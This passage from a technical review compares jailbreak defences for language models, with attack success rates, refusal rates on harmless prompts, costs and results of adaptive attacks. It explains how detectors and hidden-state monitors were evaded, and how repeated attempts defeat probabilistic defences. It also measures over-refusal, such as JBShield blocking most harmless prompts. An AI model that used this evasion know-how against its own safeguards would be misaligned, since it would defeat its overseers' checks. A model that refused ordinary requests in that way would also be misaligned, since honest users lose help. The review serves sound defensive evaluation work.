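| PAIR | SafeDecoding | 4% | 0% | 72% |
| GCG | None | 32% | 43.3% | 13% |
| GCG | SafeDecoding | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | None | 2% | 26.5% | 29% |
| AutoDAN | SafeDecoding | 0% | 0% | 20% |

PAIR succeeded in 40% of cases with EEG-Defender in that method's own tests. Comparing this figure with the 2.1% from the LED tests would suggest that EEG-Defender makes PAIR 19 times as successful.

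### Why the baselines differ

Most of the gap for PAIR probably comes from how the teams chose their prompts. Xu and colleagues ran PAIR with its published settings on 50 AdvBench requests. The LED team used EasyJailbreak, a toolkit of many attacks, with its default settings and GPT-4 to write the attacks. The EEG-Defender team generated 75 PAIR prompts per question and kept two, preferring those that had already worked. If each prompt had a 3% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of 75 would succeed about 90% of the time, so the same model could have a very low or a very high rate depending on how prompts were chosen.

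The EEG-Defender team made only two GCG prompts per question and did not select the successful ones, which may be why its GCG baseline is the lowest of the three. Attack success also depended on the chat format, which came from the software package FastChat. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded only about 5% of the time under FastChat 0.2.36, while the other attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time under version 0.2.20. The team therefore used the version that suited each attack better, generating the GCG prompts under 0.2.20 and all the others under 0.2.36.

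The teams also defined "no defence" differently. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 2 a long system prompt telling it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. The LED team left the undefended model without a system prompt and tested almost the same text as a defence, called self-reminder. In the LED team's tests, that text lowered GCG's success rate from 43.3% to 32.7%, close to the 32% that Xu and colleagues report for the undefended model. The match may be partly luck, because the two teams' results for the other attacks still differ. With the self-reminder, the LED team measured 0% for PAIR and 19.8% for AutoDAN, while Xu and colleagues measured 18% and 2%.

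The judges differ too. Xu and colleagues and the EEG-Defender team searched for different lists of refusal phrases. The EEG-Defender team removed "As an AI" and similar openings because they kept appearing in helpful answers from SafeDecoding, and added words such as "illegal" and "unethical". With this list, a refusal that opens with "As an AI" and contains no other listed phrase counts as a successful attack, while harmful instructions with a warning that they are illegal count as a refusal. For most attacks, the team generated only the first 64 tokens of the answer, so its judge couldn't detect a later switch between refusing and complying. The LED paper doesn't name the judge behind its main results.

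Keyword judges may be especially misleading for PAIR. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 9 of 50 PAIR prompts succeeded against undefended Llama 2, but the average harm score was only 1.18 on the five-point scale. If the scores were whole numbers, at most two of the 50 answers could have received a 5. Selecting from 75 prompts with a keyword judge would favour answers that avoid refusal phrases without being very harmful. The 90% baseline may include many such answers.

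### Comparisons within one paper

Comparisons are safer within a single paper, where every defence was tested with the same prompts and judge. In the LED tests on Mistral, SafeDecoding reduced the average success rate of five jailbreaks from 97.0% to 15.8%, and LED reduced it to 11.3%. The gap was widest for PAIR, at 18.6% with SafeDecoding and 8.1% with LED. For AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, it was less than two points. On Llama 2, both methods stopped nearly all attacks and differed clearly only on GPTFuzzer (5.6% with SafeDecoding, 0.9% with LED).

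The LED team used the expert that Xu and colleagues had published for Llama 2, but had to train a new one for Mistral using the default settings. They chose LED's settings for Mistral by searching through that model's layers. They also trained LED on 200 harmful prompts, while SafeDecoding's training procedure uses 36. A small advantage for LED under these conditions is weak evidence about which idea is better.

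Self-examination, a simpler method that asks the model whether its own finished answer is harmful, sometimes did as well as SafeDecoding or LED. On Mistral, it cut AutoDAN's success rate to 8.7%, lower than either of them did, but DeepInception still succeeded in 60.3% of cases. The LED paper suggests that a model has trouble finding the harmful content in DeepInception's long imaginary scenes.

In the EEG-Defender tests on Vicuna, the average attack success rate was 9.5% with SafeDecoding and 8.4% with EEG-Defender. This near tie hides large differences between attacks:

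| Attack on Vicuna | SafeDecoding | EEG-Defender |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1% | 19% |
| Wikipedia | 6% | 16% |
| GPTFuzzer | 3% | 8% |
| AutoDAN | 20% | 0% |
| PAIR | 38% | 30% |
| Refusal suppression | 8% | 0% |

On Llama 2, the average attack success rate was 5.7% with EEG-Defender and 20.0% with SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding left GPTFuzzer's success rate unchanged at 12%, and the rate for AIM, a role-play attack, rose from 0% to 18%. The altered keyword list may partly explain SafeDecoding's results, because a refusal beginning "As an AI" could count as a success. But at least one failure was real, since Llama 2 with SafeDecoding began its answer to a distractor prompt with "Sure" and then described fake grassroots campaigns as an effective way to manipulate public opinion.

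The EEG-Defender paper attributes this result to SafeDecoding's reliance on the last layer. In Llama 2, the hidden states of jailbreaks are scattered at that layer, and some lie close to those of harmless prompts, so raising the probability of a refusal may not be enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because the LED paper found that SafeDecoding stopped nearly all attacks on the same model. The selected PAIR prompts and the different judge probably also contributed.

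None of the three original papers tests all three methods, and neither do Mia and colleagues or Luo and Han. SafeDecoding can't serve as a shared baseline for comparing LED and EEG-Defender indirectly, because it let through no PAIR attacks on Llama 2 in the LED tests but 72% of them in the EEG-Defender tests.

### Helpfulness, by who measured it

The helpfulness measurements are just as hard to combine, because two of the teams rated answer quality with MT-Bench, while the EEG-Defender team measured BAR on 300 harmless prompts.

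| Tests by the inventors of | Model | Measure | No defence | SafeDecoding | LED | EEG-Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Vicuna | MT-Bench | 6.70 | 6.63 | – | – |
| SafeDecoding | Llama 2 | MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.07 | – | – |
| LED | Mistral | MT-Bench | 7.26 | 6.89 | 7.08 | – |
| LED | Llama 2 | MT-Bench | 6.55 | 5.99 | 6.48 | – |
| EEG-Defender | Vicuna | BAR | 95.67% | 77.33% | – | 89.00% |
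| EEG-Defender | Llama 2 | BAR | 94.33% | 92.33% | – | 92.33% |

SafeDecoding made the models less helpful in every row. Llama 2 lost 0.56 points in the LED tests and 0.31 in the SafeDecoding tests. Even without a defence, Llama 2's Just-Eval scores differed, at 4.445 out of five in the SafeDecoding tests and 3.17 in the LED tests.

Whether SafeDecoding reduced helpfulness more in Vicuna or Llama 2 also depends on the measure. It barely affected Vicuna's MT-Bench score, but Vicuna answered 55 fewer of the 300 harmless prompts. Llama 2's MT-Bench score fell by more, but the model answered only six fewer prompts.

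Xu and colleagues found that SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's average MT-Bench score by only 0.07. If a model normally scores 6.7 and a refusal scores 1, refusing another 18% of the questions would lower its average by about one point. SafeDecoding can therefore hardly have caused that many extra refusals on MT-Bench.

The mismatch may arise because the two sets of prompts differ, or because the keyword judge counts some helpful answers as refusals. For example, good advice about a stolen bicycle that begins "I'm sorry to hear that" contains a listed refusal phrase. SafeDecoding is particularly prone to this problem because it favours the words that refusals begin with at the start of an answer.

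SafeDecoding did cause some real refusals on Vicuna. In EEG-Defender's test of the harmless version of its GCG prompt about a social media bot, Vicuna with SafeDecoding replied that, as a text-based model, it couldn't develop one.

Answers can also get worse without becoming refusals. A BAR doesn't measure this, because a shorter or vaguer answer still counts as an answer. On Llama 2, SafeDecoding lowered the Just-Eval helpfulness score from 4.146 to 3.926 and the depth score from 3.974 to 3.825.

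Each defence therefore needs a measure that fits what it does. EEG-Defender either returns a stock refusal or leaves the answer alone, so the BAR captures nearly all of the helpfulness that honest users lose. LED can change every answer and can also make the model refuse more often, so it needs both the BAR and a measure of answer quality, but the LED paper reports only quality. The missing refusal figure matters because Wang and colleagues, who developed DELMAN, got a very low MT-Bench score when they reimplemented LED on Vicuna.

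The same tests show that some defences outside the model can make it much less helpful. In-context demonstration, which did very well on Llama 2 in the SafeDecoding tests, reduced the MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 3.96. Llama 2 with this defence also did poorly in the EEG-Defender tests, answering only 48.33% of harmless prompts.

### Speed and memory

Xu and colleagues compared the average time per token with and without each defence. SafeDecoding took 1.07 times as long as no defence on Vicuna and 1.03 times as long on Llama 2. Self-examination took 1.18 and 1.45 times as long, and having another model paraphrase the prompt took 1.80 and 2.15 times as long.

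SafeDecoding's ratio depends on the length of the answer. If the two models run one after the other and take the same time per token, an answer of N tokens needs N + 2 steps, so the ratio is

1 + 2/N

This gives 1.07 for an answer of about 29 tokens and 1.004 for one of 500. But the expert must also process the whole prompt before it can help choose the first token. If a user asks for a one-sentence summary of a long report, processing the report takes most of the time, and doing it twice could nearly double the delay.

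The expert doesn't have to double memory use, because it shares the original model's weights and adds only the LoRA weights. If these cover two attention matrices in each of Llama 2's 32 layers, a common choice, there are about 8.4 million of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 17 megabytes, compared with roughly 14 gigabytes for a complete second model. The serving software must be able to switch the LoRA weights on and off, or the operator has to load two full copies of the model. The expert also stores its own intermediate results for the prompt, about half a megabyte per token in a model of this size, until it is no longer used after the second output token. These figures are estimates, because Xu and colleagues don't report memory use.

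The EEG-Defender paper calculates the method's extra computation instead of measuring its running time. It puts the extra work at 8.37% of the model's normal work, then subtracts the 7.54% of prompts that the defence refuses, which leaves 0.83%. But it miscalculates the normal work. For the paper's average prompt and answer lengths, its formula gives about 16.9 billion operations, not the stated 73 million, so the extra work would be about 0.04% instead of 8.37%.

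That formula is also very crude because it leaves out the multiplications by the model's weights. Comparing each of 24 hidden states with two prototypes takes about 300,000 multiplications, once per prompt, whereas a model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications for every token. The added computation is negligible, and the prototypes fit in less than a megabyte.

LED adds no computation at run time, because the edited model has as many weights as the original. The operator has to do the layer search and training beforehand, and repeat both after updating the model. SafeDecoding would likewise need a new expert after an update, and EEG-Defender would need new prototypes.

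### An independent test on newer models

Mia and colleagues tested only one of the three core methods, SafeDecoding, but they used newer models and tested it alongside 15 other defences. Their test system is an agent with tools, document retrieval and memory. Qwen3.5-4B selects the tools, and either Qwen3.5-4B or Llama 3.1 8B generates the final answer.

The researchers tested both models on XSTest, with 200 plainly harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. They then ran nine jailbreak methods on 50 AdvBench requests with only Llama 3.1 8B answering, so the undefended average of 34% doesn't cover Qwen. GPT-5-mini judged whether the answers gave real help with the harmful request, and the researchers checked the jailbreak results by hand.

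The table gives some of the results for Llama. The utility score averages a judge's ratings of relevance, quality and helpfulness on the harmless prompts. The goal prioritization defence instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness.

| Defence | ASR, average of nine attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Utility score | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.00% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 13.6 |
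| SafeDecoding | 17.56% | 6.4% | 75.2% | 14.6 |
| SafeProbing | 5.11% | 6.4% | 74.6% | 15.5 |
| JBShield | 3.56% | 87.6% | 32.2% | 11.0 |
| Self-reminder | 6.44% | 22.0% | 75.3% | 14.7 |
| Goal prioritization | 6.22% | 17.6% | 63.2% | 14.3 |
| Paraphrase | 0.67% | 33.2% | 47.0% | 41.5 |

SafeDecoding roughly halved the average attack success rate, but 11 of the other 15 defences had a lower average. It did best against Cipher, whose success rate fell from 40% to 0%, and AutoDAN, whose rate fell from 76% to 28%. PAIR's rate fell only from 22% to 16%. GCG never succeeded even against the undefended model, so its results provide no information about the defences.

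DeepInception succeeded in 42% of cases without a defence and 44% with SafeDecoding, a difference of one request. This differs sharply from the original result on Vicuna. The change of judge is unlikely to be the main reason, because GPT-4's harm scores had also fallen on Vicuna. The model or its expert probably matters more, since SafeDecoding had already struggled with DeepInception on Guanaco.

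On Llama, SafeDecoding caused honest users very little inconvenience. The model refused 16 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 20 without the defence, a difference too small to mean much. The complete request took 7% longer, but nearly two-thirds of the total time went on Qwen's choice of tools. Writing the final answer took 26% longer, 5.39 seconds instead of 4.28, well above the increase of 3% to 7% per token that Xu and colleagues measured.

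SafeDecoding affected Qwen much more. The model refused 15.6% of the harmless prompts, up from 2.4%, and its utility score fell from 76.35% to 57.13%. The average request took 32 seconds instead of 72, but Qwen's reasoning before each answer also shrank from about 1,020 tokens to about 11.

SafeDecoding therefore seems to have switched off most of Qwen's reasoning, although a difference in how the software ran the model could have had the same effect. The method controls the first two tokens on the assumption that they begin the answer, but in a model that reasons first, they begin the reasoning. A refusal word there could make the model skip the reasoning, which would explain both the speed and the poorer answers. Applying SafeDecoding after the reasoning ends might avoid the problem, but Mia and colleagues report no such test.

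JBShield had one of the lowest attack success rates on Llama, but it refused 219 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts (87.6%). On Qwen, it refused 39.6%. Even on a test as hard as XSTest, a detector that blocks 87.6% of harmless prompts does not distinguish them from harmful ones. JBShield's response time on Llama was short because it refused so often, and a refusal takes less time to generate than an answer.

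SafeProbing gave the best balance. Of the ten defences that kept the average attack success rate on Llama below 10%, it was the only one that refused fewer than 10% of harmless prompts. Writing the final answer took 51% longer, close to the 48% its inventors report. On Qwen, the whole request took nearly twice as long, rising from 72 to 141 seconds.

Mia and colleagues combine security, utility and efficiency into an overall score out of 100. The undefended model came second on Llama, with 96.5, and roughly tied with SafeDecoding on Qwen, at 84.5. The researchers conclude that the models' own safety training already provides substantial protection. However, the security part of the score uses only XSTest, where the harmful requests are plain. It leaves out the nine jailbreaks, which succeeded against undefended Llama about a third of the time.

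Judging an agent only by its final answer may miss unsafe plans. In a separate test, Mia and colleagues used TRACE, an attack that breaks a harmful task into steps. The agent's plans were unsafe in 91.49% of cases, up from 26% without the attack, but only 11.54% of its final answers gave harmful help. A defence that had the model evaluate its own answer cut the share of harmful answers to 0%, but 93.62% of the plans were still unsafe. None of the four defences in this test acts inside the model, so it is unclear whether SafeDecoding or a hidden-state monitor would catch the harmful plan earlier.

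### What outside filters achieve and cost

Luo and Han tested only defences outside the model, but their results give an idea of what a defence inside it has to compete with. They first tested filters and prompt changes separately, then combined the best ones. The table shows the three combinations they recommend. Besides Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, these include WildGuard, another classifier of harmful text. The largest combination also includes GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it decides.

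| Combination | Reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality | Size of added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard check the prompt | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion parameters | −0.02 s |
| Two guards check the prompt, two check the answer | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | +0.48 s |
| Two guards check the prompt, a self-reminder is added, three guards check the answer | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | +2.16 s |

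The reductions are relative, so 50% would mean half as many successful attacks. Luo and Han averaged them over five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They measured answer quality separately on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's. The slightly negative delay may reflect prompts that the filters blocked, since an immediate refusal takes less time than an answer.

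Changing the prompt reduced attack success much less than filtering it did. A self-reminder alone reduced attack success by 18.1%. RPO, an optimised defensive suffix, reduced it by 2.2% and lowered answer quality by 16.3%.

Mia and colleagues got a very different result for the self-reminder on Llama 3.1, where attack success fell from 34.00% to 6.44%, a relative reduction of 81%. The two studies used different models, attacks and numbers of attempts. Luo and Han counted a harmful goal as achieved if any attempt succeeded, and allowed between 5 and 80 attempts, depending on the kind of attack.

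This makes a large difference to defences that reduce the chance of success without eliminating it. At SafeDecoding's average rate of 17.56% per try, 36 independent tries would give the attacker a 99.9% chance of at least one success. A defence that halves the success rate in a single-try test could look almost useless in a test that allows many tries. The filters passed the harder kind of test, so their lead over SafeDecoding is probably larger than the percentages suggest.

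Luo and Han then tried the three combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Attack success fell by between 84.8% and 100%. They left out the most advanced commercial models because attacks on them almost always failed in pilot runs.

In these tests too, a defence that rejected fewer harmless prompts sometimes lowered answer quality more. On Gemini, the two-filter combination rejected only 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts but lowered quality by 10.1%, while the largest combination rejected 8.0% and lowered quality by only 0.5%. Luo and Han attribute many of the rejections to extreme borderline cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details. Such questions are rare in ordinary use, so rejecting them hardly affects the quality score. They also suggest that the self-reminder improved some answers on GPT-5.4-mini,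 where quality rose by 1.4% with the largest combination.

Outside filters need far more memory than the three core methods. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest combination of filters takes about 14 gigabytes, as much as a second 7-billion-parameter chatbot, and the largest takes about 86 gigabytes. Several chatbots, including closed ones, can share one set of filters and the memory it uses. An operator with access to the weights could also put LED or EEG-Defender behind a filter for almost no extra memory. The benefit would depend on whether the added method stops attacks that the filter misses. Luo and Han tested no such combination.

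## Robustness when the attacker knows the defence

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from prompts written without looking at the defence. But an attacker can read how the defence works, watch how it responds and keep changing the prompt.

### What counts as an adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers should test defences against attackers who change their strategy to counter the defence and spend heavily on doing so. They distinguish three levels of access to the model:

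- full access to the weights, the hidden states and the gradients
- the ability to send any prompt and see the scores the model gives to possible outputs
- the ability to send any prompt and see only the final text

Knowing how a defence works is separate from having access, since anyone can read a published paper. In a test of MELON, a defence against prompt injection, an automated search got past it in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the paper and the code.

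Nasr and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. Encryption can reasonably depend on attackers' limited computing power, because breaking it would take more than anyone has. That reasoning doesn't apply to a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours.

Researchers often run GCG on the defended model with its usual objective, which is to make an agreeable opening more likely. Nasr and colleagues don't accept this as adaptive, because nobody has adjusted the attack to the defence. For EEG-Defender they are clearly right. Its exit test doesn't change the model's token probabilities, so GCG would get no signal about how the layers vote. LED is a harder case because its defence consists of edited weights. GCG run on the edited model would work against the edit at every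 step, even though nobody designed it to, so it seems to count as a weak adaptive attack.

General-purpose attacks can also be adaptive. Nasr and colleagues took existing kinds of attack, tuned them for each defence and used feedback from the defended system. The most important factors are whether the attacker's feedback reflects the defence and how much of it the attacker can collect.

### Averages and worst cases

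A test with fixed attacks measures the share of a set of prompts that gets through, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a harmful request and a defence stops 990 of them. The attack success rate is only 1%, but an attacker who can keep trying will probably find one of the ten wordings that still work. They would find one faster if they could tell when they were getting closer.

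Small samples add to the problem. If none of 50 prompts succeeds, the true success rate for prompts of that kind could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The result gives no bound for other kinds of prompts, which the attacker is free to use.

Nasr and colleagues report that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Fixed tests still have some use, because a defence that fails one is clearly inadequate and many would-be attackers only copy prompts they find online. But passing one is weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker.

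### No adaptive tests in the three core papers

None of the inventors of SafeDecoding, LED or EEG-Defender reports an attack designed against their own method.

For SafeDecoding, Xu and colleagues prepared prompts for each model and published them as a fixed dataset. They acknowledge that their work may lead to new attacks on SafeDecoding. As a countermeasure, they propose studying random values for α (the weight given to the expert) and m (the number of tokens the method controls).

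Randomising the settings would probably help little. Above α = 3 and m = 2, protection hardly changed in the original tests, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the exact values. Below those values, protection weakens, and an attacker could resend a prompt until the software picked a weak setting. If one setting in five failed to stop a given prompt, ten tries would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

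For LED, Zhao and colleagues describe no adaptive test in their main text or appendices. They seem to have reused one set of prompts for every defence. Their results for a filter that rejects improbable-looking text are identical to those for the undefended model on every attack but GCG, whereas fresh runs of attacks that involve chance would normally differ slightly.

The EEG-Defender paper also tests its defence with prepared prompts. Its discussion of limitations covers multi-turn attacks and models that process images, but not an attacker who knows about the exit test.

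Each method depends on a premise that such an attacker would have to overturn:

- SafeDecoding needs a refusal to stay among the likely first tokens, and it needs the expert to refuse when the original model complies.
- LED needs a jailbreak to resemble a plainly harmful request closely enough that the edited layers treat both alike.
- EEG-Defender needs a jailbreak to be closer to refused prompts than to harmless ones in about half of the layers that vote.

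Some fixed attacks already break these premises without being designed to. EEG-Defender missed 44% of the PAIR prompts that worked on undefended Llama 2, although PAIR takes no account of hidden states. Derya and Sunar object to SafeDecoding and similar methods because these methods rely on the safety signals that jailbreaks are designed to suppress. The objection is reasonable, but they didn't test it by attacking SafeDecoding.

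An adaptive attack on any of the three defences may fail, because the attacker has to defeat the defence and still get a harmful answer, and these two aims can conflict. How strongly they conflict has to be measured for each method.

### Twelve defences and what broke them

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published or commercial defences. They used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants. SafeDecoding, LED and EEG-Defender were not among the 12. The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

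| Defence | Method | Mainly meant to stop | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | further training | jailbreaks | 100% |
| RPO | optimised text added to the prompt | jailbreaks | 96% and 98% (two attacks) |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | marking or repeating the trusted text | prompt injection | above 95% |
| StruQ | further training | prompt injection | every case tested |
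| MetaSecAlign | further training | prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | separate detector | prompt injection | above 90% |
| PIGuard | separate detector | prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | secret test of the input | prompt injection | every case tested |
| MELON | second run with a hidden task | prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. Success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1% with the benchmark's own attacks, and MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the automatic judge hadn't misclassified them.

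Ten of the 12 defences deal mainly with prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads. For jailbreak defences that act inside the model, the relevant result is for circuit breakers. Average attack success rates were below 10% in their inventors' tests, while adaptive search had a 100% success rate. These figures measure different things, because an adaptive search can make many attempts at each harmful goal. But a determined attacker can do the same, so the higher figure is the better guide to what such an attacker could achieve.

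Nasr and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result. They group circuit breakers with defences trained on known attacks, and conclude that such training doesn't carry over to new ones. But the inventors of circuit breakers trained models on harmful answers to avoid depending on particular attacks. The failure suggests instead that either a model can write harmful text from hidden states that the training didn't disrupt, or the disruption is too weak to withstand a prolonged search.

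A second team reached the same result by a different method. According to Derya and Sunar, Schwinn and Geisler needed only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation to reach a 100% success rate on both published circuit-breaker models. The attack changes the vectors that represent the prompt instead of its words, so it requires control over how the model runs, which a customer of a hosted chatbot doesn't have.

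On a selected set of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An automated adaptive test can therefore show that a defence is broken, but a low success rate may only mean that the search was too weak.

### JBShield's own adaptive test

An adaptive test run by a defence's own inventors can mislead, as it did with JBShield. JBShield flags a prompt only if its hidden states show both harmful content and signs of a jailbreak. Its inventors tested it against a version of GCG adjusted to the defence and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B.

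Derya and Sunar wrote an attack on the same model that was better adapted to JBShield. It succeeded in 40.6% to 53.4% of cases against the detector alone, depending on the settings and the set of harmful requests, and in 23.5% to 30.7% against the full system, which also steers hidden states. To check whether the original calibration had been unlucky, they recalibrated JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt. The attack then succeeded in 43.6% to 64.1% of cases against the detector and 26.4% to 38.0% against the full system.

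The detector figures seem to leave out requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. The 53.4%, for example, is 47 successes among 88 candidates, from 100 requests. Counting all 100 would lower the rate to 47%, still far from zero.

The figures for the full system are also odd. JBShield steers only the prompts it flags, and its detector flagged almost none in this test, so steering should have made little difference. The lower rates suggest the test applied steering to every prompt. If so, the full system might do no better in practice than the detector alone.

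JBShield flags a prompt only if it detects both signs of a jailbreak and harmful content. It detected signs of a jailbreak in every attack prompt but almost never detected harmful content, so it let almost all of the prompts through.

### A rebuilt detector and its limits

Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's hidden states align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, giving 15 numbers that they call a fingerprint.

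RTV compares the fingerprint with those of 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which TrajGuard also uses, and takes the smaller of the two results:

score = min(distance to harmless group, distance to harmful group)

A high score means the prompt resembles neither group. If the distances are 2 and 9, the score is 2 and the prompt passes as harmless. If they are 9 and 2, the prompt also passes, because the model should refuse a plainly harmful request without help. If they are 7 and 8, the score is 7 and RTV flags the prompt as unusual. In the tests, the median score was 2.7 for both ordinary groups and 7.1 for the prompts made to defeat JBShield.

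This design needs no examples of jailbreaks, and it gives the attacker no single signal to suppress. When set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts made to defeat JBShield. At 1%, it caught 81% of them. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be high for a busy service, given that Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of real exchanges.

Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of its fingerprint, calibration data and threshold. Their two attacks succeeded in 4% and 7% of cases. The search could easily make the model comply, but rarely while keeping the fingerprint normal, because the two aims pushed the hidden states in opposite directions.

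This is one of the more encouraging adaptive results for a defence that reads hidden states, but three things limit it. The first is that the stronger attack on RTV needed only about 515 steps per prompt, close to the 500 that Nasr and colleagues give as the normal length of a GCG run. That is 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield took, but the JBShield attack was unusually short, at about 40 steps.

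The search also stopped at 600 steps, and most attempts reached or approached that limit. The stronger attack's successful attempts took only 181 steps on average, so a longer search of the same kind might not add many successes, though a different kind of search might.

The third limitation matters most. RTV detected only 58% of ordinary PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, even though nobody had tuned them to evade it. JBShield detected 77% and 97%, but it had been given examples of each attack. Although an undetected prompt doesn't always produce a harmful answer, an attacker who knew these figures would start with PAIR and skip the optimised attack. The 7% therefore applies only to one family of attacks on one model, and the worst case is probably higher.

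Derya and Sunar also cite a 2024 study in which Bailey and colleagues got past leading monitors of hidden states, including some based on the Mahalanobis distance, by making the states of harmful prompts look harmless.

### ReFuse and the effect of more attempts

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called ReFuse on a diffusion language model. This kind of model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in several at a time over many rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Every blank has a hidden state from the beginning, so a detector can examine the answer's positions before any of them are filled in.

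ReFuse uses two simple classifiers, one for the hidden states of the prompt and one for those of the blanks. It combines their scores as

s = λ·(prompt score) + (1 − λ)·(answer score)

and refuses if s reaches a threshold. With λ = 0.6, a prompt score of 0.2 and an answer score of 0.9 give 0.48, so a strong signal from the blanks can make up for a weak one from the prompt.

On LLaDA-8B, the combined defence, ReFuse, reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks across nine sets of harmful prompts to 3.31%, compared with 11.27% for the prompt classifier alone and 63.29% without a defence. ReFuse helped most against DIJA, an attack that mixes blanks into the prompt, which succeeded in 63.43% of cases against the prompt classifier and 8.57% against ReFuse. The refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 12.22% to 15.56%.

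On Dream-7B, another diffusion model, ReNeLLM still succeeded in 87.22% of cases with ReFuse on, though the average over all nine sets was only 13.23%.

For the adaptive test, Hazimeh and colleagues gave a version of PAIR the detector's score after each attempt. Its success rate rose with the number of rewriting rounds, reaching 11.11% of the harmful goals after nine. Fixed PAIR prompts succeeded in only 0.56% of cases.

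These two figures measure different things, because a goal in the adaptive test counts as achieved if any candidate works. Repetition could explain much of the gap. If each attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 5% after nine attempts and about 11% after 21. The rewriting program may have produced more than one candidate per round, so it isn't clear how much the score helped.

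The 11.11% figure is not an upper limit either. Hazimeh and colleagues say that they didn't test an attacker who uses the classifiers' gradients, and nothing suggests that the success rate would stop rising after nine rounds. Still, they were right to report how the rate rises with the number of attempts, because an operator learns much more from that than from a single percentage.

### What real attackers can see

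People who build defences often reply that these tests assume an unrealistically strong opponent, because a customer of a hosted chatbot has no access to the weights, the hidden states or a detector's score. This criticism is fair for some results. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated attacks on separate detectors received the detector's confidence score, which a sensible operator would keep secret.

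But even when the score is secret, attackers can still learn from refusals. In the same study, human participants with limited information produced 123 successful prompt injections against detectors, even under the strictest conditions. The attack that reached a 76% success rate against MELON needed no knowledge of how MELON worked.

A defence built from the three core methods as published would also be hard to keep secret. Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral are open models, Xu and colleagues released their expert model for Llama 2, and the harmful and harmless prompts used by EEG-Defender come from a public dataset. An attacker could build a close copy of a defence that used these components and study it in private. A defence that used a closed model and the operator's own training data would be harder to copy, but prompts optimised on one model sometimes work on others.

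### The price of an attempt and the risk of a ban

Hosted services can charge per prompt and close the accounts of people who misuse them. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, an optimised attack, normally runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short suffix. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, that would cost $256, which would deter a casual user but hardly a criminal group with something to gain. Rewriting attacks such as PAIR need far fewer queries.

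Banning accounts may be the better deterrent. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the operator closes an account after ten suspicious prompts. An attacker then has about a 10% chance of success per account, and needs seven accounts for about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The protection this gives depends on how hard it is to open another account.

A ban also needs a detector with few false alarms. With EEG-Defender, the share of harmless prompts that Vicuna answered fell by almost 7 percentage points. If each of these extra refusals counted as suspicious, an honest customer would reach ten suspicious prompts after about 150 requests and lose the account. SafeDecoding and LED make a refusal more likely but don't flag the prompt, so an operator who wanted to ban attackers would need a separate way to identify them.

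None of these measures makes the model itself more robust, but they can reduce actual harm. A test that allows unlimited free attempts doesn't measure that benefit. A defender who relies on these measures should include them in the test and report how many attempts and accounts an attacker needed.

### Combining imperfect defences

Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated and either could block a prompt. If they missed the same attacks, the second would add nothing. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that both detectors miss, so the combined miss rate is usually higher than the product of the two rates.

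Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks got past the model and every detector they tested, even when several detectors were combined. They conclude that adding more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, though they consider detectors useful against less skilled attackers. Luo and Han's combined filters did much better, but they were tested against attacks selected using undefended models.

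The rule for combining signals also affects robustness. JBShield's second signal made evasion easier, because the attacker had to suppress only one of the two. Letting either signal block the prompt forces the attacker to suppress both, but causes more false alarms. In the tests of ReFuse, a version that let either classifier refuse had almost the same average attack success rate as the weighted combination (3.74% against 3.31%), but it refused 20% of XSTest's harmless prompts instead of 15.56%.

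Combining defences is most promising when evading one check makes another harder to evade. RTV and Sentinel both showed some of this effect, and Sentinel was harder to evade than a single-layer guard. The best evidence for combined defences is probably the long human attacks on Anthropic's combination of a probe and a language model, but those attacks covered a narrow range of subjects, and Anthropic controls the whole system.

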